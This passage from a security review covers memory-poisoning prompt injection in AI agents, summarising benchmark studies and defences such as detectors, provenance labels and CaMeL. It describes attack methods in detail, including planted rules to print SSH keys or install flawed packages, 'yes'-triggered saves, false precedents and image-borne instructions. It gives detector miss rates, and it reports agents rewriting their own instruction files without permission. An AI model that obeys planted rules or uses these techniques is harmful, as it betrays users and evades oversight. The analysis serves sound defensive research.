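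Most of the successful attacks left little for a user to notice. In 55.71% of trials with a retained rule, averaged across the four pairings, Wang and colleagues found that the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the legitimate task, and showed no anomaly such as looping or contradicting itself. Checking that the log looks normal would not catch these attacks either, so the tester has to compare the agent's specific decision with the correct one.

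Attacks that changed how many times an agent should attempt an operation were easier to see. Agents adopted the rule in only 35% of eligible trials but showed anomalies in 31%. This objective, one of twelve, accounted for 36 of the 101 anomalous trials involving outside content. An alarm based on odd behaviour would therefore catch some disruption, but very few changes of supplier or recipient.

The precision of these figures is doubtful. Within each pairing, all three repetitions retained the same number of rules, and the retention rate was identical for all twelve objectives. Independent runs of a language model would normally vary more than that. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every trial as independent although many share a template. GPT-5 also judged the results, including its own.

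### Relevance, elapsed sessions, scope cues and images

Wang and colleagues ran four smaller studies with a single exposure and no follow-up message. They carried only the agent's own memory into the later session and ran that session whether or not the agent had retained the rule. Retention was between 15% and 60%, much lower than in the main study. The cases and the transferred state also differed, so the missing follow-up may not explain all of the drop.

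A planted rule told the agent to rank a particular option first. With GPT-5, OpenClaw retained the rule in 60% of cases when the option closely matched what the user wanted and in 30% when it matched poorly, while adoption fell from 45% to 20%. For Claude Code, retention fell from 50% to 25% and adoption from 35% to 15%. A courier's request on a page about delivery prices is highly relevant, so testing the assistant with an obviously unrelated request would probably underestimate the risk.

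In a third condition, the rule was meant to replace the user's ranking with an unrelated summary. Adoption fell to 5% for OpenClaw and 2.5% for Claude Code. This condition changed both the rule's relevance and the definition of success, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the other two.

Claude Code spent zero, two or four sessions processing unrelated business records between reading the injected rule and doing the later task. With GPT-5, it had the rule in memory in 60, 56 and 52 of 120 cases, respectively, and made the attacker's choice in 42, 39 and 36. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made the attacker's choice in 30, 27 and 24 cases. Ordinary work removed some rules, but slowly. These results can't show how many rules would remain after a month, because four sessions is a short time for an office assistant and nobody asked the agent to correct or delete anything.

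Retention and adoption also fell when a field stating which record a rule applied to named the wrong record. Claude Code's retention with GPT-5 fell from 60% to 40%, and adoption from 45% to 25%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, retention fell from 50% to 30% and adoption from 35% to 20%. The agents evidently used the field, but not consistently. In some GPT-5 cases, the agent explained away the mismatch and applied the rule anyway. The attacker can also edit the field, so a correct label isn't evidence that the rule has authority.

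The last study used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 and pictures of web pages. A seller's image contained an instruction to remember a preference for the lowest-scoring product, while the legitimate task was an ordinary ranking. The agent retained the preference in 126 of 240 cases and adopted it in 96, or 40%. When the same words appeared as text, it adopted the preference in 102 cases. A filter that examines only text would miss the instruction in the image.

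In this study's clean control, where the image contained no instruction, the agent still ranked the attacker's product first in six of 240 cases (2.5%). It also did so in six of the 114 cases where it read the injected image but did not retain the rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory check missed some influence or that the image affected the agent in another way. But at the control rate, about three of those 114 cases would be expected by chance, so six is weak evidence for either explanation.

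### Bad Memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once a hostile rule is in an agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on coding and personal finance, and a small programming project. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

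The researchers planted three rules themselves. The first, in an instruction file that loads automatically, was to add code to every new Python file to print the user's private SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers. The second, in a file of coding preferences, was to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws. The third, in a general behaviour file, was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary request for code or for advice on everyday spending. The table gives the attack success rate over ten trials.

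| Model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Both of the stronger models always refused to print the key but usually installed the package, which looks like routine project setup. GPT-5.2's 0% installation rate is misleading because the model accepted the rule but left the user to run the installation. In one example, it also moved the rule from the preferences file to AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. Counting installations would record this as a failed attack, even though the move gave the rule more influence.

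The columns can't be used to rank the three aims, because each rule was in a different file. The workspace also contained an older rule requiring brand neutrality, and both Claude models mentioned it when they rejected the card. The injection might succeed more often in an office without such a rule. Gadgil and colleagues don't report how often the models recommend that card without the planted rule, so part of GPT-5.5's 100% may be its normal advice.

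Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack fails in all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (one-sided 95% bound, assuming independent trials). The results also show how much chance can matter. With the same rule and task, Haiku printed the key in 80% of trials in the single-session test and 60% in the first session of a longer test.

#### Repeated and combined attacks

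Gadgil and colleagues also ran three sessions in a row. The first and third gave the agent tasks that the rule affected, and the second gave it an unrelated task during which it might tidy up its files. Each cell below shows the attack success rates in the first and third sessions, then the share of sequences in which the rule was still in the files at the end.

| Model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
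|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100%; kept 100% | 80%, 10%; kept 100% | 10%, 0%; kept 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%; kept 100% | 70%, 90%; kept 100% | 0%, 0%; kept 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0%; kept 0% | 0%, 0%; kept 100% | 40%, 20%; kept 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0%; kept 20% | 80%, 10%; kept 100% | 100%, 90%; kept 100% |

Haiku became more likely to print the key because its first session had put the code into a project file. In the third session, it found that file and treated the code as an established practice. The user's own software now contained, in effect, a second copy of the rule. Haiku's rate for the package fell from 80% to 10% because the flawed package was already installed, so the drop is less reassuring than it might seem. A later test that starts from the changed environment needs a measure of success that accounts for earlier installations.

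Opus followed few of the rules but left nearly all of them in place. In one case, it identified the card rule as a probable injection, refused to follow it and offered to delete it. If the user doesn't reply, the rule remains for the next session, which might use a weaker model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the rule about the private key and wrote a security rule of their own. That protects the user here, but it also shows these agents can rewrite their instruction files without the user's permission.

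When the researchers ran different attacks in sequence, the order affected the results. Opus installed the package in 70% of trials when the package attack came first, and in none when it came after the private-key attack. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 50% and 0%. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the first attack made the models suspicious. The conversation doesn't carry over between sessions, so any suspicion would have to come from the files. Opus always left the private-key rule in place in these sequences, and the rule may have made it distrust everything around it. After the card attack, Opus still installed the package in 70% of trials.

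#### The claim about outside content

*Bad Memory* states in its abstract that it is difficult to get an agent to overwrite its memory files using untrusted outside content, and its introduction lists this among the findings. However, none of the reported experiments tests this claim. The researchers planted every rule in advance and did not study how a rule gets into a file, which they considered out of scope.

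The claim is based on informal trials during an initial exploration, which a footnote describes as attempts that "do not trivially succeed". The discussion and limitations sections repeat the point without giving the number of attempts, the wording used or the success rate. A failed first attempt may mean that the agents resist this attack well, or only that the wording was poor.

The workspace's behaviour file included an instruction to save anything useful without asking, even if it did not come from the user. If the informal trials used that file, the agents resisted even though the conditions favoured the attacker. But the file probably affected the other results too. An agent told to maintain its own instructions has more reason to delete a bad rule, so the deletion rates may not apply to a more cautious setup.

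### Why the results disagree

SPI-Benchmark, *MemHarmBench* and *Bad Memory* tested different things. Xie and colleagues sent the attacker's text as a query, Wang and colleagues had the user ask the agent to adopt a convention, and Gadgil and colleagues measured only what happened once the attacker's rule was in place. Comparing only the summaries could therefore give the misleading impression that SPI-Benchmark and *MemHarmBench* found it easy to store such a rule, while *Bad Memory* found it nearly impossible.

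The two benchmarks' results differ less when their rates have the same denominator. Among stored instructions, about 52% took effect in SPI-Benchmark (the average end-to-end rate divided by the average write rate), compared with 59% to 76% in *MemHarmBench*. Among all trials, the rates were 38.3% in SPI-Benchmark and 49.5% to 62.5% in *MemHarmBench*. Differences in tasks, models and attack aims could explain the remaining gap.

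The conflicting results on outside content are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stored and later acted on content from a stranger's email. In the image study in *MemHarmBench*, an instruction also entered memory in more than half of cases during an ordinary ranking task. I would give these measured results more weight than the informal trials in *Bad Memory*. The type of file may still matter, because an agent could guard its main instruction file carefully yet save a stranger's preference as an ordinary memory. None of the studies compares the two types of file by sending the same request to the same model.

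The three studies also cover a limited range of models. *MemHarmBench* ran Claude Code mainly with GPT-5 and Gemini, so its main results don't describe Claude Code with the Claude models that most of its users have. *Bad Memory* tested Claude models, but not the write stage. None of the three studies tested OpenClaw with a Claude model, and none covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in October 2026. A buyer can't infer a newer model's result from that of an older model in the same family, since GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable than GPT-5.2 to two of the three rules in *Bad Memory*.

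### What a test report should state

An honest report gives enough detail to show which attack the agent resisted. The example below is for the office assistant, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Product version, model and settings; memory on; notes file loads in every session |
| Delivery | A supplier's web page, opened with the browser tool |
| User's task | Compare delivery prices, with no request to remember or adopt anything |
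| Trials | 10 wordings, 20 trials of each |
| Rule stored | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Rule loaded later | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Wrong courier booked | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| End to end | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Clean control | Wrong courier booked in 0 of 200 |
| Rule set by the office manager | Followed in 19 of 20 |
| State carried over | Notes, contacts, settings and jobs; no conversation history |
| Judging | Exact match on the courier's name; a person read every change to the notes |
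| Excluded trials | 3, after the browser crashed, each replaced by a new trial |
| Not tested | Email, images, scheduled runs and other models |

The user's task is the easiest entry to leave out, and it can change the result the most. A finding that the agent stored the rule in 12% of trials means something different if the employee asked for prices than if the employee told the assistant to adopt the supplier's conventions.

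The report should also give the results for each wording, because 20 trials of one wording test only one attack. Suppose all 24 stored rules in the example came from two of the ten wordings. Those two would have succeeded end to end in 15 of 40 trials, or 37.5%, and an attacker who discovered either would have no reason to use the other eight.

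## Training the model and filtering what it reads

If a test shows that the office assistant saves the courier's alias, developers can try to train the model to ignore the request. Whoever runs the agent can also mark outside text as untrusted or scan it before the model receives it. These defences can stop the assistant from storing a bad rule, but they do little about a rule it has already stored.

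### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers teach a model an instruction hierarchy by training it on conversations that contain conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt might say to reply in English while a web page says to reply in French, and the training rewards the model for following the system prompt. With enough varied examples, the model should apply the same ranking to conflicts that weren't in its training. The courier's profile arrives in a tool response, which ranks below the employee's request, so the assistant should compare the prices and leave the notes file unchanged.

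The ranking only covers instructions, though. "Our usual courier is this firm" looks like information, which a model is supposed to take from tool responses. Once that sentence is in a notes file that loads with the system prompt, the ranking gives it higher priority than it had in the tool response.

StruQ and SecAlign are research methods that train a model to resist injection. StruQ uses reserved markers to put the user's instruction and the outside text in separate fields, and it strips those markers from the outside text so that a page can't forge them. It then trains the model on examples where the outside text contains an instruction and the correct answer is one that doesn't follow it. SecAlign pairs each example with a safe answer, which does the user's task, and an unsafe one, which follows the injection. It then trains the model to make the safe answer more likely relative to the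 unsafe one.

In the courier's case, both answers in such a pair would compare the delivery prices correctly, but the unsafe one would also save a line to the notes file. A model trained only on injections that replace the user's task may not learn to avoid this, so a developer who wants protection against standing instructions should include pairs that differ only in what the agent stores.

### Marking outside text

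Marking needs no training. The program puts delimiters around the courier's profile, or a special character between its words, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything marked this way as untrusted. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model reads the request last.

Either method might stop the assistant from obeying an explicit request to follow the firm's feed. The alias is harder to stop because it is phrased as a fact. The marks also disappear if the assistant saves the alias in its own words.

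### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that checks outside text before the model receives it, and blocks or cleans anything that resembles an injection. PIGuard is a classifier with 86 million parameters, so running it on every page takes little compute. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters. DataFilter and CommandSans are meant to remove the hostile wording and pass on the rest. That would suit the courier's profile, since the office still needs the prices.

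Other detectors test how a text affects a model instead of examining its wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One, DataSentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. The courier's profile would probably pass, because it only concerns future deliveries and contains nothing that conflicts with repeating the key. This may partly explain why DataSentinel missed most of the emails in WhisperBench.

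MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. MELON could therefore catch an assistant that calls its notes tool because of the courier's profile. It would have no tool call to compare if the program updated memory automatically at the end of the session.

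### Why requests for lasting change are hard to detect

Most injection detectors were trained on attacks that hijack the agent immediately, such as by telling it to abandon its task and send somebody a file. The courier's requests are polite, suit a page about deliveries, and cause no visible harm on the day the agent follows them. A detector strict enough to catch them would also start to block honest suppliers who describe their ordering procedures.

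In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (June 2026), Dash, Ge and colleagues measured this problem with a benchmark called MPBench. They first identified four channels through which text enters an agent's long-term memory.

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as given.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant or useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
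- Compaction summarises a long conversation, and the program stores the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a skill, a reusable procedure for similar tasks.

Dash and colleagues then list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. Two more are in developers' prompts, where the rules about what to save are vague and the compaction instructions don't require the model to treat outside text differently from the user's words.

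The remaining five are in the agent's design. Nothing checks a memory after the agent decides to save it and before it is written. Text from every source shares one context. An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying a long enough document. The agent saves new skills without inspection, and if it also improves its skills automatically, it can build later versions around a hostile step because that step ran without an error.

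MPBench has 3,240 attacks in six classes, set in tasks such as email, web browsing and running code. Explicit command insertion openly tells the agent to remember something. Conditional command insertion tells the agent to save a rule if the user says something like "yes" or "sure", which the user will probably do for some other reason. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several wordings so that the summary presents it as important.

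The other classes contain no obvious command. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a false policy or preference as a fact, much as the courier might call itself the office's usual firm. False precedent insertion gives the agent an invented record of a successful past task to copy. Skill-procedure insertion adds a hostile step to a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they inspected the agent's memory, and if it contained the rule, they asked a related question in a new session. Their "attack success rate" is the share of attacks that were stored, so it measures only the write stage. OpenClaw has no skill-writing channel, so the last class applies only to Hermes.

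| Attack class | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw followed it, of those stored | Hermes stored it | Hermes followed it, of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
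| False precedent insertion | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

False facts succeeded end to end in about 0.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes, though both agents used the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes having looser rules about what to save and loading memory into every session. The OpenClaw version they tested loaded memories only when the agent searched for them, so its low follow rates may not hold for newer versions that load MEMORY.md automatically.

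OpenClaw stored 18.3% of the open commands but 67.9% of the conditional ones, which waited for a "yes". The model can evidently treat a user's reply to an ordinary question as permission to save a rule, so this attack matters to anyone who relies on asking the user.

These results are for one model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as external data instead of having a tool fetch it. The label might have made the agent more careful than it would be in normal use, or the simpler delivery might have made the attack easier.

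### What the detectors missed in MPBench

Dash and colleagues ran four detectors on the attacks and on harmless text. They call an attack "strong-signal" if its wording contains a recognisable command or trigger, and "weak-signal" if it looks like legitimate content. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory attacks and tested them again.

| Detector | All attacks detected | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless text flagged |
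|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

Even the best detector, PromptArmor, missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged attacks, so its flags would be misleading as warnings.

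Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining doesn't meaningfully help because the weakness is structural, though their own figures are a little more encouraging. Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks, and it cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45.0% to 8.7% while improving its detection. But no detector, retrained or not, caught half of the weak-signal attacks, and a detector can't learn which courier the office chose from more training on wording.

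The researchers don't say how many attacks these rates are based on. Most of the percentages fit a sample of 300, with 180 strong-signal attacks and 120 weak-signal ones. If the sample was that small, minor differences such as PromptArmor's drop after adaptation could be due to chance.

False alarms matter more in an office than they might appear to from the table, because almost everything the assistant reads is harmless. Suppose it reads 5,000 pages and messages a month, five of which contain a disguised request. At PromptArmor's original rates, it would catch about two of the five and flag about 50 harmless items. Somebody would have to review everything flagged, or the assistant would lose about 50 legitimate items without anyone noticing. The harmless examples in MPBench include text that the agent was right to save, so the false alarm rate on ordinary office reading could be different.

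A missed attack does less harm if the agent rarely stores injected text. OpenClaw, for example, saved only 8.3% of the false facts even without a detector. Dash and colleagues favour screening text when it is stored, because a program can then check whether the source was allowed to set the rule.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see how an attempt turns out and reword it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that were adapted in this way. They used automated methods that repeatedly proposed, scored and improved an attack, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but the following were against prompt injection.

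| Defence | Method | Result with an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% attack success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on paired answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Running the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

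Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, and the rates for the two prompting methods were as low as 1%. DataSentinel also failed in every case, although Nasr and colleagues measured it differently. Each defence had its own test, so the table shouldn't be used to rank them.

Many of the attacks that got past the detectors looked harmless because they presented the attacker's action as a routine step required by company policy. A careful supplier would word a standing instruction the same way. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

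These attackers had advantages that the courier lacks. They could use a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The courier publishes one page and may never learn what a visiting assistant did with it. But a determined firm could buy the same assistant, or download the same detector, and test its attacks privately. The ready-made code behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also shows how one person's successful wording could reach many companies that lack the skill to write it.

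Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. An office would probably benefit from using them, since most injections found on public websites so far have been crude.

### How developers have responded

Nasr and colleagues argued that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the attacks need to improve alongside the model during training. OpenAI has since adopted this approach on a large scale. In December 2025, it updated Atlas, its browser agent, after internal testing uncovered a new class of injections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

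Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, rewarding it for injections that worked. The attacker tried its injections on Atlas in a simulation, and OpenAI trained Atlas to resist those that succeeded. In one example, a user asked for help with an out-of-office reply, and an injection in an email in the inbox made Atlas send a resignation instead. After the update, Atlas detected the injection.

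OpenAI also advised users to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to do whatever their emails need. For example, an employee who asks the office assistant to "sort out our deliveries" gives it more reason to adopt a supplier's conventions than one who asks it only to compare three prices.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the automated attacker, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. They acknowledge that it was trained less on images and on attacks that take several turns. Both gaps matter for standing instructions, since a seller can put a request in a picture and MPBench's conditional attack needs a second turn.

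Developers also continue to use human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI bodies in Britain and the United States helped write the paper.

### The latest results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query in internal tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance.

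Gray Swan's benchmark is a more independent check. It contains 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Anthropic reported a lower figure for Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, scored 16.5%. Sol scored 20.0% on that benchmark and 27.0% in OpenAI's card, so the two companies evidently used different sets of attacks. The 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%.

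The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Such results can depend heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that puts the same model in its own agent may not get the lower rate.

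OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September, come closest to the office assistant's situation. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks that tried to get it to disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Another 2,638 attempts, in which the attacker revised one email based on the agent's responses, also failed. Human testers found some successful attacks, but these usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

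With zero successes in 16,600 emails, the true success rate would probably be below 0.02% (one-sided 95% bound) if the emails were independent. But emails in the same run share a context, and a dot that has already noticed several attacks may become suspicious of the rest. If only the 100 runs are independent, up to about 3% of such runs could still contain a success.

OpenAI's sections on prompt injection and dots' robustness don't describe any test that plants a rule in one session and checks for its effect in another. Gray Swan's benchmark targets harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments, and saving a courier's name is not that kind of action. The low rates are good evidence that current models resist overt hijacking, but an office would need results from a two-session test to know whether its assistant can adopt a default set by a supplier.

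OpenAI tested whether dots keep the limits of one task separate from those of the next, though without an attacker. Each test had a first task, several related tasks and a final one, all in the same persistent environment. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but it flagged moderate ones in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. One kind of moderate breach was carrying information between unrelated tasks, which is also how a planted default would spread.

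### Small failure rates and thousands of pages

Astra's 99.79% means that about one in 480 injections succeeded. An office assistant's risk depends on how many injections it meets. Suppose it reads 60,000 pages and messages a year and fails at the same rate when one contains an instruction to store a rule.

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in every million public web pages. At that rate, the assistant would meet about 0.5 injections a year, and the expected number of successes would be

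$$60{,}000\times0.000008\times0.0021\approx0.001.$$

One office could reasonably ignore this risk, but a vendor with 10,000 similar customers would expect about ten successful injections a year, and each could leave a rule that keeps working until somebody removes it.

Now suppose that the office has a public email address and that 1% of what the assistant reads contains an injection. That makes 600 attempts a year, and the expected number of successes rises to

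$$600\times0.0021\approx1.3.$$

If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.9979^{600}$, or about 72%.

The 72% is probably too high because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts, like repeated fetches of a feed, are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan measured attack success rates against that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The expected number of successes is still 1.3 whether or not attempts are independent.

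## Restricting who may set a standing instruction

Even if an injected instruction fools the model, a program outside the model can refuse to save it. It makes sense for builders to start with the measures that remove the most opportunities for attack and add questions to the user last, because people can answer only a few carefully.

### Removing write access

The employee asked the office assistant to compare delivery prices. That task needs a browser but no way to change persistent state, so the program can start the session without the notes tool, the scheduler or the settings. The model then has no tool for saving an alias, even if the courier's profile leads it to try.

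The inventory will include some less obvious routes. A general file-editing tool can change an instruction file, so the operating system should make those files read-only for the agent. Automatic memory updates don't need a tool call. The program can switch them off for research tasks, or give the update procedure only the employee's own messages, leaving out both the web pages and the assistant's replies, which may repeat what a page said.

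The tools also have to be chosen before the model reads any outside text. One simple arrangement is to separate research sessions, which can open web pages but can't save anything, from settings sessions, which can save things but can't open web pages. This is somewhat less convenient, because "find a good courier and make it our default" becomes two jobs.

### Storing settings in typed fields

A notes file can hold any sentence, including an instruction, but a typed field holds only one kind of value, which ordinary code can check. "Usual courier" could be a field that accepts a supplier number from the office's approved list. A scheduled job could consist of a source from another approved list, a task from a short menu, and an end date.

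Fields that determine where parcels, money or messages go need a list of allowed values as well as a type. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts Bob's email address from chat messages, and the program accepts only an email address. An attacker can't fit an instruction into that field, but the attacker's own address would pass the type check.

Some useful notes, such as a reminder that the loading bay is hard to find, don't fit any field. The program can keep these as free text but load them outside the system prompt, as reference material with low authority. It can also block them from setting the courier or recipient.

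### Recording where stored text came from

The next step is to attach provenance to everything the agent saves. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) record who wrote each memory, when, from what source, and which earlier memories influenced it. They also digitally sign each record so that any later change can be detected. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) recommends mandatory labels on memory writes, search results and tool outputs. The labels must also outlast the session. NeuroTaint, a tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves them with the agent's state and restores them when a later session loads that state.

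The role tag on a message does not reliably show who wrote it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) found that OpenClaw gave messages from a group chat the same "user" role as messages from its owner, even when a stranger in the group had written them. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on all five models tested. A "Summarize with AI" link causes a similar problem by putting a company's words into the user's message box. The program should therefore record which account each message came from and how it arrived, such as "typed by the office manager", "filled in by a link" or "posted in a group by a contractor".

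### Refusing some changes and holding others

Once the program has these records, it can refuse any standing instruction that doesn't trace back to a user with the right to set it. An employee's request to read a page doesn't authorize standing instructions found on that page.

The program should hold a change for review in less clear cases: when a user asks for a lasting change whose content comes from a web page, when the new value contradicts an existing one, or when part of the provenance is missing. No session should load a change while it awaits review, and the change should lapse if nobody approves it.

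Forcepoint's scoring method is one way to decide which memories to hold or reject. As Faizan describes it in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the method adds 30 points for wording such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar vendor or contact, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as vendor details. An explicit request to remember the courier would score 80. "Our usual courier is this firm" would score 50, or 90 if an existing memory named another courier. This ranking seems sensible, since the contradiction is the best clue that something is wrong.

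Faizan reports no detection or false alarm rates, so this remains a proposal. The article's demonstration program uses a different scale, with 25 points for each signal and a cut-off of 50. An unconfirmed memory containing the word "support" or "contact" would reach the cut-off without any other warning sign, so the program would reject many harmless notes.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

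Information-flow control enforces these rules more rigorously. It labels each piece of data by origin, carries the labels along as a program uses the data, and checks them before any important action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, applies this method to agents. Nikolaou and colleagues describe how it works.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted content.
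2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted page, the interpreter passes the page to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

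In the courier's case, the plan would be to open some pages, extract a price from each and show the employee a comparison. The profile could corrupt the price that the quarantined model returns, but it couldn't add a step that saves an alias, because the privileged model had finished the plan before the assistant opened the profile. If the employee had asked the assistant to save the cheapest firm as the default, the plan would include a write and the profile might influence which firm it saved, so the label and the policy would have to stop a bad value.

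CaMeL plans in advance, which makes it awkward for jobs where the next step depends on what the agent finds. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AgentDyn, in which CaMeL scored zero for usefulness on such tasks. AgentDyn was automated, and CaMeL relies partly on user confirmation, so it might be more useful in an office where people can answer its questions.

CaMeL's restricted Python is another weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. CaMeL also checks only one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs and can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a change. It has to simplify loops to do this, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

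### When a summary mixes trusted and untrusted text

Suppose the office manager tells the assistant that parcels go out on Tuesdays, and a courier firm describes itself in its profile as the office's usual courier. The assistant saves a note that parcels go out on Tuesdays with the usual courier, and includes the firm's name. A signature on the note would correctly identify the assistant as its author, but would not show that some of the information came from the courier.

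CaMeLoT gives a derived value the least trusted label among its inputs, so the whole summary would become untrusted, including the part about Tuesdays. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases, but that distrusting everything derived from outside text could prevent much of an agent's useful work. *AgentKernel* (2026) reports that labelling a whole session this way makes most of its memory unusable, and labels each memory separately instead.

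Ouyang and Hou try to measure how much each ingredient contributed. They number trust from 0, for text from the user, to 3, for outside text. A new memory $c$ then gets the label

$$T(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\;T(p),$$

where $P_c$ is the set of ingredients, $w(p,c)$ is the estimated influence of ingredient $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the influence is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't. If the courier's profile had an influence of 0.6 and the threshold were 0.3, the summary would get the profile's label of 3.

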